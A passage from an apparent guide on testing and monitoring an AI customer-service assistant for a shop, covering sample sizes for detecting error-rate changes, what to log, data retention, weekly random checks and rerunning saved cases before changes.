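| From 3% to 2% | about 3,800 |
| From 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |

These are answers, so a system that answers only three quarters of its questions needs a third more questions than answers. The answers should also come from different conversations, because ten replies to the same confused customer may all repeat one mistake, and they carry much less information than ten replies to ten customers.

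Running both versions on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the new version removed errors without adding any, about 520 questions would be enough to detect the fall from 3% to 1.5%. The real number is between 520 and 1,500 if the two versions tend to fail on the same questions. The shop can run this comparison on live requests by sending each one to both versions and showing the customer only one reply. It can't test the hidden version on later turns, because the customer responds to the reply on the screen.

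### What to log and when to test again

To find out why an answer was wrong, the shop has to be able to reconstruct it. For each request, it should keep:

- the customer's message and the order facts the model received
- the retrieved passages and the version of the policy they came from
- the versions of the model, prompt, schema and search index
- the record and reply as the model wrote them, before any check changed or blocked them
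- the result of each check, and whether the case went to the customer, to staff or to the payment program
- later corrections, complaints and staff decisions

The unchecked output matters because a working check hides the problems it catches from customers. The quotation check could start rejecting three times as many records because the model, the prompt or the index has got worse, and customers might not notice.

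These logs contain personal data, so the shop needs to set a date for deleting them and restrict who can access them. The Government Digital Service keeps questions, answers and the underlying model responses for 12 months, and its system rejects questions that contain an email address, phone number or card number.

The seven reports to the Home Office suggest that complaints can't replace a random sample. Users may also trust a familiar name too much to notice errors. In the first GOV.UK Chat pilot, some people dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because of the website's reputation, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

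A small weekly sample is useful for spotting sudden failures. If staff read 50 random answers a week and 2% of answers normally contain an invention, they will find four or more such answers by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks, or about once a year. Finding four or more can therefore serve as an alarm. If the rate jumped to 10%, there would be about a 75% chance of an alarm in the first week. Small changes take longer to detect because they require a larger sample, and collecting 1,500 answers at 50 a week takes 30 weeks.

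The shop should rerun all its saved cases before it changes the model, prompt, schema, search tool or policy. It should also rerun them regularly, perhaps monthly, because a provider can change its service without the shop's involvement. When an alarm goes off, the logged versions show what changed, and rerunning the failed requests with the previous version can confirm the cause.

The shop also needs a new test when customers' requests change, even if the software stays the same. In December and January, many more people will be returning gifts, and the policy may have no rule for gift returns. The shop should test those cases in November and weight them by their share of last winter's requests.
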